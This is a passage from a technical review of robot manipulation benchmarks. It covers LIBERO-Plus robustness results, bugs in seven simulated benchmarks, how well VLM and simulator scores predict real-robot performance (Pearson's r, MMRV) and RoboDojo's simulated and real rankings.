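| Image noise | 75.8 | 90.2 | 89.0 | 89.3 |
| Object layout | 74.2 | 79.1 | 84.5 | 77.6 |
| All variants | 69.6 | 80.0 | 84.4 | 79.5 |

The ABot-M0 column comes from *RoboSeed*, which used the same trained model that scored 96.75% on standard LIBERO. Overall, the model succeeded on 8,027 of 10,030 variants (80.03%), still a drop of about 17 points, mostly on camera and arm changes.

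*CogACT2* reports the π0.5 scores. π0.5 came out in April 2025, six months before LIBERO-Plus, but Fei and colleagues did not include it among the ten policies they tested. Part of the apparent progress since October 2025 therefore reflects their choice of policies. Two 2026 models have scored slightly higher without extra training. *StellaVLA* (2026) reports 85.1% for a VLA that receives a structured demonstration along with the instruction. *ZimaBlue* (2026) reports 86.7% for a WAM, and 92.0% after training on LIBERO-Plus data.

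Not every new policy has improved this much. *Leap-VLA* (2026) reports a total score of 69.2% for a VLA designed for fast control, with 80.4% on the easiest of the benchmark's five difficulty levels and 53.3% on the hardest. The policy does well with moved cameras but scores only 53.5% under changed lighting, one of the easiest factors for the policies in the table. A total score can hide this weakness, so a developer whose robot will work near a window should check the lighting column.

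Differences of a point or two between the leading policies are hard to trust because the benchmark's software can add text to the instruction, and teams may handle that text differently. In the camera tests, the policy may receive a normal instruction followed by the camera settings from the file name. When Chen, Zhou and colleagues removed this text, the score of π0.5 on the camera variants of LIBERO-Object rose from 84.3% to 92.4%. *ELMO* (2026) describes the same fault and removes the text before testing.

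*RoboSeed* also proposes scoring each model from 0 to 100 on each of task success, cost of further training, running cost, research value and how well others can check the result. Ma and colleagues scored 12 trained models this way but did not rank them overall, because they had not fully measured running costs and the test conditions differed.

On RoboTwin 2.0, a version of ABot-M0 with a 2-billion-parameter VLM averaged 83.8% after 214 GPU-hours of training. A 4-billion-parameter version from the same VLM family averaged 85.5% after 288 GPU-hours, and a 9-billion-parameter version from a newer family averaged 83.8% after 509. Each version was trained only once, so the gaps between scores may be partly chance, and the GPU-hours are more useful for now. The policy that scored 96.75% on LIBERO uses the same design as one that scored 47.8% on RoboCasa's humanoid tasks, where it controls two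 arms, two hands and a waist.

### Bugs in seven simulated benchmarks

Chen, Zhou and colleagues found the faults in LIBERO-PRO and LIBERO-Plus while studying methods that make a VLA respond faster. These methods approximate the policy's calculations, so they shouldn't make it better at tasks, yet some faster versions scored higher than the original. They compared the objects' paths with the area the scoring software accepts, then checked the instructions, demonstrations and code. They found 22 bugs in seven benchmarks, including nine in RoboTwin 2.0 and three each in RoboCasa, LIBERO-Plus and VLABench, a simulated benchmark of longer tasks.

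Nine of the bugs are mismatches between the instruction and the scoring. In one RoboTwin task, the robot is instructed to put a shoe on a mat, but the software also requires the toe to point in a particular direction. Without that extra rule, the success rate of the original π0.5 rose from 65% to 74% and that of the fastest version rose from 68% to 69%, so the original went from three points behind to five points ahead.

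Six bugs affect the instruction or scene at the start of a rollout. In a RoboCasa task about moving drinkware, the starting counter and the destination can be the same, in which case the robot succeeds before it moves. After the fix, π0.5's success rate fell from 20% to 0%. The instruction in a RoboDojo task is to put the remaining objects in a drawer, but there are none on the table.

The other seven bugs make runs hard to repeat. LIBERO doesn't require a specific version of its physics simulator, MuJoCo, and the version affects the images the policy receives. On one bowl task, π0.5 had a success rate of 62% with version 3.8.1 and 88% with version 3.3.2. That 26-point difference is larger than most claimed improvements on LIBERO, so developers should record the simulator version with every score.

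The researchers also list four design limitations, where the software works as intended but leaves something out. In one, the software often checks only where an object ends up. In a RoboTwin task about putting bottles in a bin, a robot knocked a bottle off the table, the bottle rolled into the accepted area, and the software recorded a success. Requiring the gripper to be above the bin just before the bottle falls lowered the success rate of one fast version of the policy from 28% to 22% and left the original policy at 24%.

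Objects can also be far too light. RoboTwin's hammer weighs one gram, and a LIBERO mug weighs 31 grams. When the researchers increased the mug's mass to 300 grams, π0.5's success rate on a microwave task fell from 94% to 60%. Part of this drop may have occurred because the policy had trained on demonstrations with light objects. In a task with a fan, training on the corrected mass raised the policy's score from 38% to 53%.

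These results don't show how much the bugs change a benchmark's overall ranking, because the researchers looked first at tasks with suspicious scores and published before-and-after figures for only some of the repaired tasks. Some of the reversals are also small. The RoboTwin scores are whole percentages, consistent with 100 rollouts each, so a shift from three points behind to five points ahead could partly be chance. The changes to LIBERO-PRO's goal tests are too large to explain by chance.

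### Uses for an old benchmark

Jiang and colleagues still recommend the five benchmarks for everyday development, including quick experiments, debugging and comparison with a team's own earlier runs. LIBERO suits this because training data, code and published results are easy to find. If a policy's score drops from 96% to 80% after a change to its image processing, something probably broke, and the developer can learn this from LIBERO even if it does not measure general skill.

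The probe's scores are also a useful minimum for new policies. If a new VLA scores 75% on LIBERO-Spatial after normal fine-tuning, it is 24 points behind a small policy that can't read. The cause may be a fault in the data format, the camera set-up or the training, which is easier to find in LIBERO than on a robot. Standard LIBERO scores are also needed to interpret results on the perturbed versions. A policy that scores 50% with a blurred camera has lost 47 points if it normally scores 97%, but 29 points if it normally scores 79%.

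Authors can also cite the audit when a reviewer asks for results on a weak benchmark, and offer a stronger one instead. Reviewers can use it to question a small gain that a paper presents as progress. A team that reports a small gain should publish the result of every rollout, along with the starting scenes, simulator version and training data. With those results, a gain as small as three successes in 500 can pass the audit's test, provided the new policy succeeds in every scene where the old one did.

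## Whether suite scores predict what a real robot does

Developers who pick a VLM for its pointing score assume that a VLA built on it will control an arm better, and those who pick a VLA for its success rate in simulation assume that it will also do better on hardware. Researchers have tested both assumptions and found that they hold much better for large differences between models than for small ones.

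### From answering questions to moving an arm

In *VLM4VLA*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) turned nine open VLMs with 1.7 to 31 billion parameters into robot policies by adding the same small output network to each. This network adds less than 1% to the VLM's parameters and converts its internal state into a chunk of actions. The researchers then trained all the weights of each model on the same robot data. The policies received one camera image and no robot state, so they couldn't infer their movements from the arm's position alone. The scores below are each model's best across several saved versions and replanning intervals.

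| VLM inside the policy | Parameters (billions) | CALVIN (of 5) | SimplerEnv, WidowX | LIBERO-Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 2.1 | 4.14 | 49.0% | 55.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 31.1 | 4.08 | 44.8% | 46.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 8.3 | 4.06 | 46.8% | 45.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 8.8 | 4.04 | 58.3% | 46.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 4.4 | 3.94 | 56.3% | 44.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 3.8 | 3.86 | 48.0% | 43.0% |
| PaliGemma 1 | 2.9 | 3.51 | 55.3% | 44.2% |
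| PaliGemma 2 | 3.0 | 3.41 | 57.3% | 46.2% |
| KosMos-2 | 1.7 | 3.10 | 60.4% | 55.0% |

The researchers compared these results with the VLMs' scores on general image questions and found a high correlation on CALVIN but no apparent correlation on SimplerEnv or LIBERO-Long. Even on CALVIN, the correlation seems to come mainly from the gap between the Qwen models and the other three, and the smallest of the six Qwen models did best. The general scores are also rough, because the researchers had to approximate them for PaliGemma and KosMos-2 from those models' own tasks.

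The simulated benchmarks also rank the models differently. The rank correlation between CALVIN and SimplerEnv scores is −0.65, so no single question-answering score could predict both well. KosMos-2, the smallest model, comes last on CALVIN and first on SimplerEnv.

However, some of this disagreement is noise. Each SimplerEnv score rests on 96 rollouts. If all nine models were equally good, chance would give their scores a standard deviation of nearly four points, and the actual figure is just under six. On LIBERO-Long, seven of the nine models score between 43.0% and 46.8%, too close for 500 rollouts to separate. So the scores may be uncorrelated partly because these two tests can't distinguish the models.

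Other design choices can matter more than the VLM. ThinkAct, a VLA built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, scored 70.9% on LIBERO-Long, while the plain policy with the same VLM scored 45.0%. ThinkAct also receives the robot's state and had extra reinforcement learning. The 26-point gap is twice the difference between the best and worst VLMs in the table.

### Training a VLM on pointing and spatial questions

In an experiment from the same study that bears more directly on grounding and spatial tests, Zhang and colleagues built policies from Qwen2.5-VL models that had extra training on embodied skills. Training on RoboPoint's data improved pointing by about 20%, a spatial data set raised the VSI-Bench score by about 15%, and questions drawn from robot recordings raised the score on their own test by 60%. But none of the seven specially trained models beat the original on CALVIN. Most did slightly worse, and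 their results varied more between saved versions. A model trained on a mix of embodied and general image questions came closest to the original.

The experiment shows that a developer can raise a pointing score without improving the policy. VLMs that already point well may still have an advantage, because the researchers did not compare the nine original VLMs on pointing or spatial tests. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) similarly argues that training for embodied reasoning benchmarks can raise scores without improving action prediction. It attributes part of the problem to the step in which developers turn a VLM into a VLA.

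One likely reason is that robot training has to change how the model processes images. When Zhang and colleagues froze the image encoder, the CALVIN score fell from 3.86 to 2.86 for Qwen2.5-VL-3B and from 3.51 to 0.50 for PaliGemma 1. Freezing the word embeddings made almost no difference. In another test, they trained Qwen3-VL-4B to predict a real arm's recorded movements as text, then built a policy on it with the image encoder frozen. The policy scored 45.7% on SimplerEnv, against 27.6% without the first step, but only if the image encoder could change during that step. Because that step used real images, the improvement can't simply come from getting used to simulated ones.

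Researchers are looking for better predictors. *Sensorimotor Alignment* (2026) proposes one that developers can calculate from a VLM's internal features before any robot training, and tests it on the SimplerEnv results of eight of these VLMs. Noise in those results makes any predictor checked against them harder to judge. The ranking of the VLMs by capability is also uncertain. *Revisiting Embodied Chain-of-Thought for Generalizable Robot Manipulation* (2026) swaps VLMs inside one fixed training recipe, but orders them only "roughly" by capability because some lack comparable public scores.

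Grounding and spatial tests are useful for ruling out weak base models. Some pretraining is clearly necessary, since policies that started from random weights did far worse on CALVIN and SimplerEnv. But a lead of a few points on Where2Place or VSI-Bench is a poor reason to prefer one strong VLM to another. Training each finalist on the same robot data and running rollouts is a better test, and it is practical for small models. Zhang and colleagues trained all but the largest on eight GPUs, for 30,000 to 50,000 steps per benchmark.

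This caution applies less to systems like PointArena's arm, in which the VLM's point is itself the command.

### Two measures of agreement between simulator and robot

All the results in *VLM4VLA* come from simulation, so they depend on how well simulators predict physical robots. Li and colleagues built SimplerEnv to make that prediction and used two measures to check it. Pearson's r shows how closely simulated scores follow real ones along a straight line, from −1 to 1:

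r = Σ(Rᵢ − R̄)(Sᵢ − S̄) / √(Σ(Rᵢ − R̄)² × Σ(Sᵢ − S̄)²)

Rᵢ is policy i's success rate on the robot, Sᵢ is its success rate in simulation, and R̄ and S̄ are the averages. The other measure, mean maximum rank violation (MMRV), shows how costly the simulator's ranking mistakes are:

MMRV = (1/N) × Σᵢ maxⱼ vᵢⱼ

vᵢⱼ is the gap between the real success rates of policies i and j if the simulator ranks them in the wrong order, and zero otherwise. The formula takes the largest vᵢⱼ for each policy and averages these values over all N policies, so zero is a perfect result.

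Suppose a developer tests four policies on a robot and in two simulators.

| Policy | Real robot | Simulator 1 | Simulator 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 60% | 35% |
| B | 50% | 30% | 60% |
| C | 45% | 35% | 30% |
| D | 10% | 5% | 5% |

Each simulator swaps one pair of neighbours in the real ranking, so Spearman's rho is 0.8 for both. Simulator 1 swaps B and C, which are only five points apart on the robot, so its MMRV is (0 + 0.05 + 0.05 + 0) / 4 = 0.025. Simulator 2 swaps A and B, which are 30 points apart, so its MMRV is (0.30 + 0.30 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 0.15. Pearson's r is 0.99 for Simulator 1 and 0.61 for Simulator 2. A developer who trusted Simulator 2 would deploy B, which scores 30 points lower than A on the robot.

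Both measures depend on which policies the researchers include. If all the policies have similar real success rates, small random differences can change r a lot. MMRV, in contrast, can never exceed the largest real gap between two policies, so a simulator that ranked ten equally weak policies at random would have an MMRV near zero.

On the Google robot tasks, SimplerEnv had an r of 0.924 and an MMRV of 0.056. A common shortcut, checking how closely a policy's predicted actions match held-out human recordings, did much worse, with an r of 0.308 and an MMRV of 0.375. But three of the six policies were the same model, RT-1, saved at the start of training, 15% of the way through and at the end. These three differ so much in ability that a fairly crude simulator could probably rank them.

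A different test by Li and colleagues is more convincing because they made the prediction before testing the real robot. In simulation, a policy called Octo-Base was very sensitive to the arm's appearance, succeeding 0% of the time with the simulator's original arm colours and 29.3% with one set of corrected colours. They then wrapped the real arm in gift paper, and Octo-Base's performance again dropped more than a rival policy's.

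### Checks with newer policies

SimplerEnv agrees less closely with real robots for newer policies. *AutoEval* (2025), which runs real-robot tests automatically, found that remaining differences between simulation and reality affect some policies more than others, so simulated and real rankings can differ. SimplerEnv also pastes a photograph of the real room behind the simulated objects, which works only if the camera stays still. *PolaRiS* (Jain, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out that this rules out policies with a wrist camera, which most current VLAs use.

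*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compared three simulators with a real arm. The researchers matched nine tabletop tasks in simulation and reality and ran five policies (π0, π0-FAST, π0.5, GR00T N1.6 and GR00T N1.7). They ranked the policies separately under each of four kinds of change: lighting and image quality, layout, instruction wording, and objects. The table shows the averages.

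| Simulator | Spearman's rho | Pearson's r | MMRV |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimplerEnv | 0.400 | 0.402 | 0.128 |
| VLA-Arena | 0.575 | 0.725 | 0.060 |
| REALM | 0.700 | 0.785 | 0.030 |
| REALM, after light fine-tuning | 0.875 | 0.878 | 0.015 |

These averages combine very different results. VLA-Arena's ranking of the five policies matched the real-robot ranking exactly when the wording changed, but the rank correlation was zero when the lighting or image quality changed. The real-robot rankings are also uncertain, because each is based on about 45 rollouts per policy (five for each task and kind of change), which gives a margin of error of up to 15 percentage points in success rate.

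The simulators also differ in which changes hurt policies most. On the real arm, unfamiliar objects generally hurt most, followed by new layouts and new wording, and visual changes hurt least. REALM showed the same order. In VLA-Arena, new layouts hurt most, so a developer who relied on it might work on the wrong weakness. SimplerEnv had no test with unfamiliar objects.

A policy trained on real images may fail in a simulator only because the images look unfamiliar, and fine-tuning helps with this. In REALM, fine-tuning on five demonstrations per task improved agreement with the real robot, and ten gave the best result. With twenty, the policies' sensitivity to the different changes matched reality less well than with no fine-tuning, probably because they had started to memorize the simulated tasks. Finding the best number required real results, so a developer with no robot data would have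 to guess.

Jain and colleagues rebuilt real rooms in simulation. A user films a scene for two to five minutes, and software turns the video into a 3D copy that looks realistic from any angle, including a wrist camera's. Making a new test scene takes under an hour. The team briefly fine-tuned four VLAs on about 350 simulated demonstrations from other scenes, then compared the models' results in simulation with their results on a real robot in six environments. The correlation between the two averaged r = 0.9, and the lowest was 0.81.

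In the same comparison, LIBERO was almost no help in choosing between policies, even though it used about ten times as much compute as PolaRiS. The researchers fine-tuned each policy on LIBERO and ran 4,500 rollouts per policy. Nearly all the policies scored between 90% and 95%, although their performance on the real robot ranged from strong to weak.

Four policies are a small sample, though, and a single policy can inflate the correlation. *AnyRank* (2026) compared real results with rollouts in Ctrl-World, a video world model. The overall correlation was high only because the group included PaliGemma-binning, an early VLA. Among the other policies, the rollouts predicted the real ranking poorly. PaliGemma-binning is also one of the four policies in PolaRiS, so it may account for part of the high correlation there too.

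*RoboWorld* (2026), another learned simulator, reports more optimistic results, with an r of 0.989 and a rank correlation of 0.970 with real results for eight policies, using 100 GPU hours. GPT-4o judged whether each generated rollout succeeded, although it is an unreliable judge of recordings in FailBench. Agreement improved as the researchers added scenes and tasks. A developer using such a tool to choose between two strong policies should first recompute the correlation without the weakest policies.

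### Comparing policies on physical robots

Real-robot tests avoid these problems but are slow, and small differences in lighting or object placement can change the outcome. *RoboArena* (2025) therefore compares policies in pairs. An evaluator at one of seven institutions chooses any task and scene, runs two policies one after the other without knowing which is which, and records which did better. Both policies in a pair face the same conditions, so lighting can differ between laboratories without favoring either one.

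The organisers combine the comparisons into a ranking. *AnyRank* does this for 15 RoboArena policies with a version of the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each policy a strength. Ignoring ties, the chance that evaluators prefer policy A to policy B is

P(A beats B) = a / (a + b)

where a and b are their strengths. If A's strength is 3 and B's is 1, evaluators should prefer A three times out of four.

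*RoboColosseum* (2026) reports that the original RoboArena results came from 612 comparisons, or more than 1,200 rollouts, of seven policies. The resulting ranking was closer to an exhaustive reference ranking than one from conventional testing at a single site. A preference between two policies doesn't show how often either succeeds, so a policy can win most of its comparisons and still fail most of its tasks. The evaluators also chose which tasks to try, so the results are hard to use for diagnosing a particular weakness.

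Chen, Kimble and colleagues (2026) argue in *ManipulationNet* that earlier tests combined at most two of three qualities: realism, comparable results and open access. Simulators aren't realistic, few teams can attend competitions, and nobody checks that laboratories using standard sets of objects follow the rules. ManipulationNet therefore sends identical kits of objects to laboratories around the world. A software client gives each team its instructions in real time and sends the results to a central server, where the organisers score them and a person checks them. One group of tasks tests physical skills, and another tests reasoning with as little physical difficulty as possible.

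Because every team uses its own robot, a ManipulationNet score measures the whole system, including the gripper and cameras. That is useful to a company deciding whether its product is ready, but less useful for comparing two VLAs.

*RoboChallenge*, a large-scale real-robot test by Yakefu, Xie and colleagues (2025), comes mostly from researchers at one company, Dexmal, together with Hugging Face. Benchmarks rarely use a developer's own robot, and RoboDojo's published results can be used to check how far rankings carry over from one robot to another.

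### How RoboDojo tests policies

Chen and colleagues built RoboDojo with a simulated part and a real part. The 42 simulated tasks fall into five groups, each with its own kind of difficulty:

- The 12 generalization tasks are run half in standard scenes and half with new backgrounds, lighting and objects, and up to 25 pieces of clutter.
- The six memory tasks depend on something no longer visible. In one, the robot has to remember what passed on a conveyor belt and later pick a matching object.
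- The eight long-horizon tasks have many steps, such as sorting several objects into different places.
- The eight precision tasks leave little room for error, such as inserting tubes into narrow holes.
- The eight open tasks set goals that are missing from the training demonstrations.

Each policy gets 50 rollouts per task. Human experts controlling the simulated arms remotely completed 76% of their attempts, so most of the tasks are feasible. The best policy at launch, Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA, completed 8.8%. Its partial-credit score on the generalization tasks fell from 22.0 in standard scenes to 1.6 in random ones.

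The real-robot part has 18 tasks, six on each of three two-armed robots (the ARX X5, Piper and Piper X). Chen and colleagues recorded 100 demonstrations per task for training. Each policy gets ten trials per task, or 180 in all. Before each trial, the operator lays a picture of the intended scene over the live camera image and moves the objects until the two match. Three people score a recording of each trial without knowing which policy it shows, and the trial's score is the average of their scores. Teams can appeal a score.

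A full run of 180 trials with π0.5 took 202 minutes, including the time to reset the scenes. Preparing for the trials took more work, because the team recorded almost 18 hours of demonstrations and trained each policy separately for each robot. A simulated run with π0.5 took about seven hours on eight consumer graphics cards and needed no manual resets.

Several rules make the leaderboard harder to game. Official results must come from RoboDojo's own evaluation system, and they must cover three training runs for the simulated tasks and all three real robots. The organisers also run each policy on hidden scene layouts. Developers must release the trained model, code and settings before their result counts as verified, and the organisers publish the videos. No company may fund or take part in the official evaluation.

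Even with these safeguards, the main scores still come from public layouts, which anyone can study, and the hidden layouts serve only as a consistency check. Under the July 2026 rules, the release requirement also keeps closed models such as GPT-6 Astra from becoming verified entries, however well they perform.

### RoboDojo's simulated and real rankings

Chen and colleagues tested ten policies on both parts. The table shows their partial-credit scores out of 100 as of 3 July 2026.

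| Policy | Simulated tasks | Real tasks | ARX X5 | Piper | Piper X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 11.4 | 22.9 | 27.7 | 32.0 | 9.1 |
| X-VLA | 10.1 | 7.6 | 6.8 | 15.9 | 0.1 |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-0 | 6.9 | 7.9 | 15.0 | 7.6 | 1.2 |
| StarVLA-α | 6.4 | 4.1 | 0.0 | 12.0 | 0.5 |
| GalaxeaVLA (G0) | 5.8 | 9.0 | 3.4 | 22.0 | 1.7 |
| π0 | 3.5 | 5.8 | 8.1 | 9.0 | 0.3 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 2.9 | 5.9 | 9.3 | 6.8 | 1.4 |
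| InternVLA-A1 | 2.5 | 12.0 | 10.0 | 23.2 | 2.7 |
| DM0 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Spirit v1.5 | 0.2 | 1.6 | 0.0 | 4.0 | 0.7 |

The researchers call the two rankings "only partially aligned". The published averages give a rank correlation of 0.58 and a Pearson's r of 0.70. Most of the agreement comes from the extremes, since π0.5 is first on both lists and DM0 and Spirit v1.5 are last on both. Among the seven policies in between, the rank correlation is −0.21, so the simulated scores don't usefully predict their real order. The MMRV for all ten is only about 0.045, better than SimplerEnv's original 0.056, but the real scores are so low that most ranking mistakes involve real-score gaps of only a few points.

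InternVLA-A1 changes rank the most, from eighth in simulation to second on the real robots. It completed 13 of its 180 real-robot trials, and 11 of those were in two Piper tasks, stacking bowls and standing bottles upright. The two best policies in simulation, Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA and Spatial Forcing, are missing from the real-robot results.

RoboDojo's real tasks aren't copies of its simulated ones, so this comparison doesn't measure how realistic the simulator is. A policy could rank differently on the two parts just because the tasks need different skills. The simulated average also includes the open tasks, where all ten policies scored close to zero, and the real part has no such group. To test the simulator's realism, a developer would need matched tasks like the nine in *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation*.

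The policy rankings on the three real robots don't match closely either. The rank correlation between any two robots is between 0.51 and 0.64, or between 0.10 and 0.37 without the best and worst policies. Xiaomi-Robotics-0, for example, comes second on the ARX X5 and seventh on the Piper. Each robot has its own six tasks and training data, so the hardware is only one possible cause. But a developer with a fourth type of robot can't assume that the mid-ranked policies would keep the same order on it.

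When the team ran three policies through all 18 tasks three times, each policy's overall success rate had a standard deviation of at most 1.3 percentage points. The 5.6-point lead of π0.5 over InternVLA-A1, 12.8% to 7.2%, is therefore probably real, while the half-point gap between GalaxeaVLA and Xiaomi-Robotics-0 could easily be chance. The repeats used the same trained models, so they don't show how much retraining would change the scores. Results on single tasks varied far more, as expected with ten trials each.

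Real trials also revealed faults that don't show up in simulated scores. Several policies shook, repeated useless movements or made unsafe contact, and DM0 moved so erratically that operators had to watch it closely. Shaking that only loses points in simulation can break equipment on a real robot.

These real-robot results date from July 2026, so they don't include the newer policies that Yang and colleagues say have since doubled the best simulated score.
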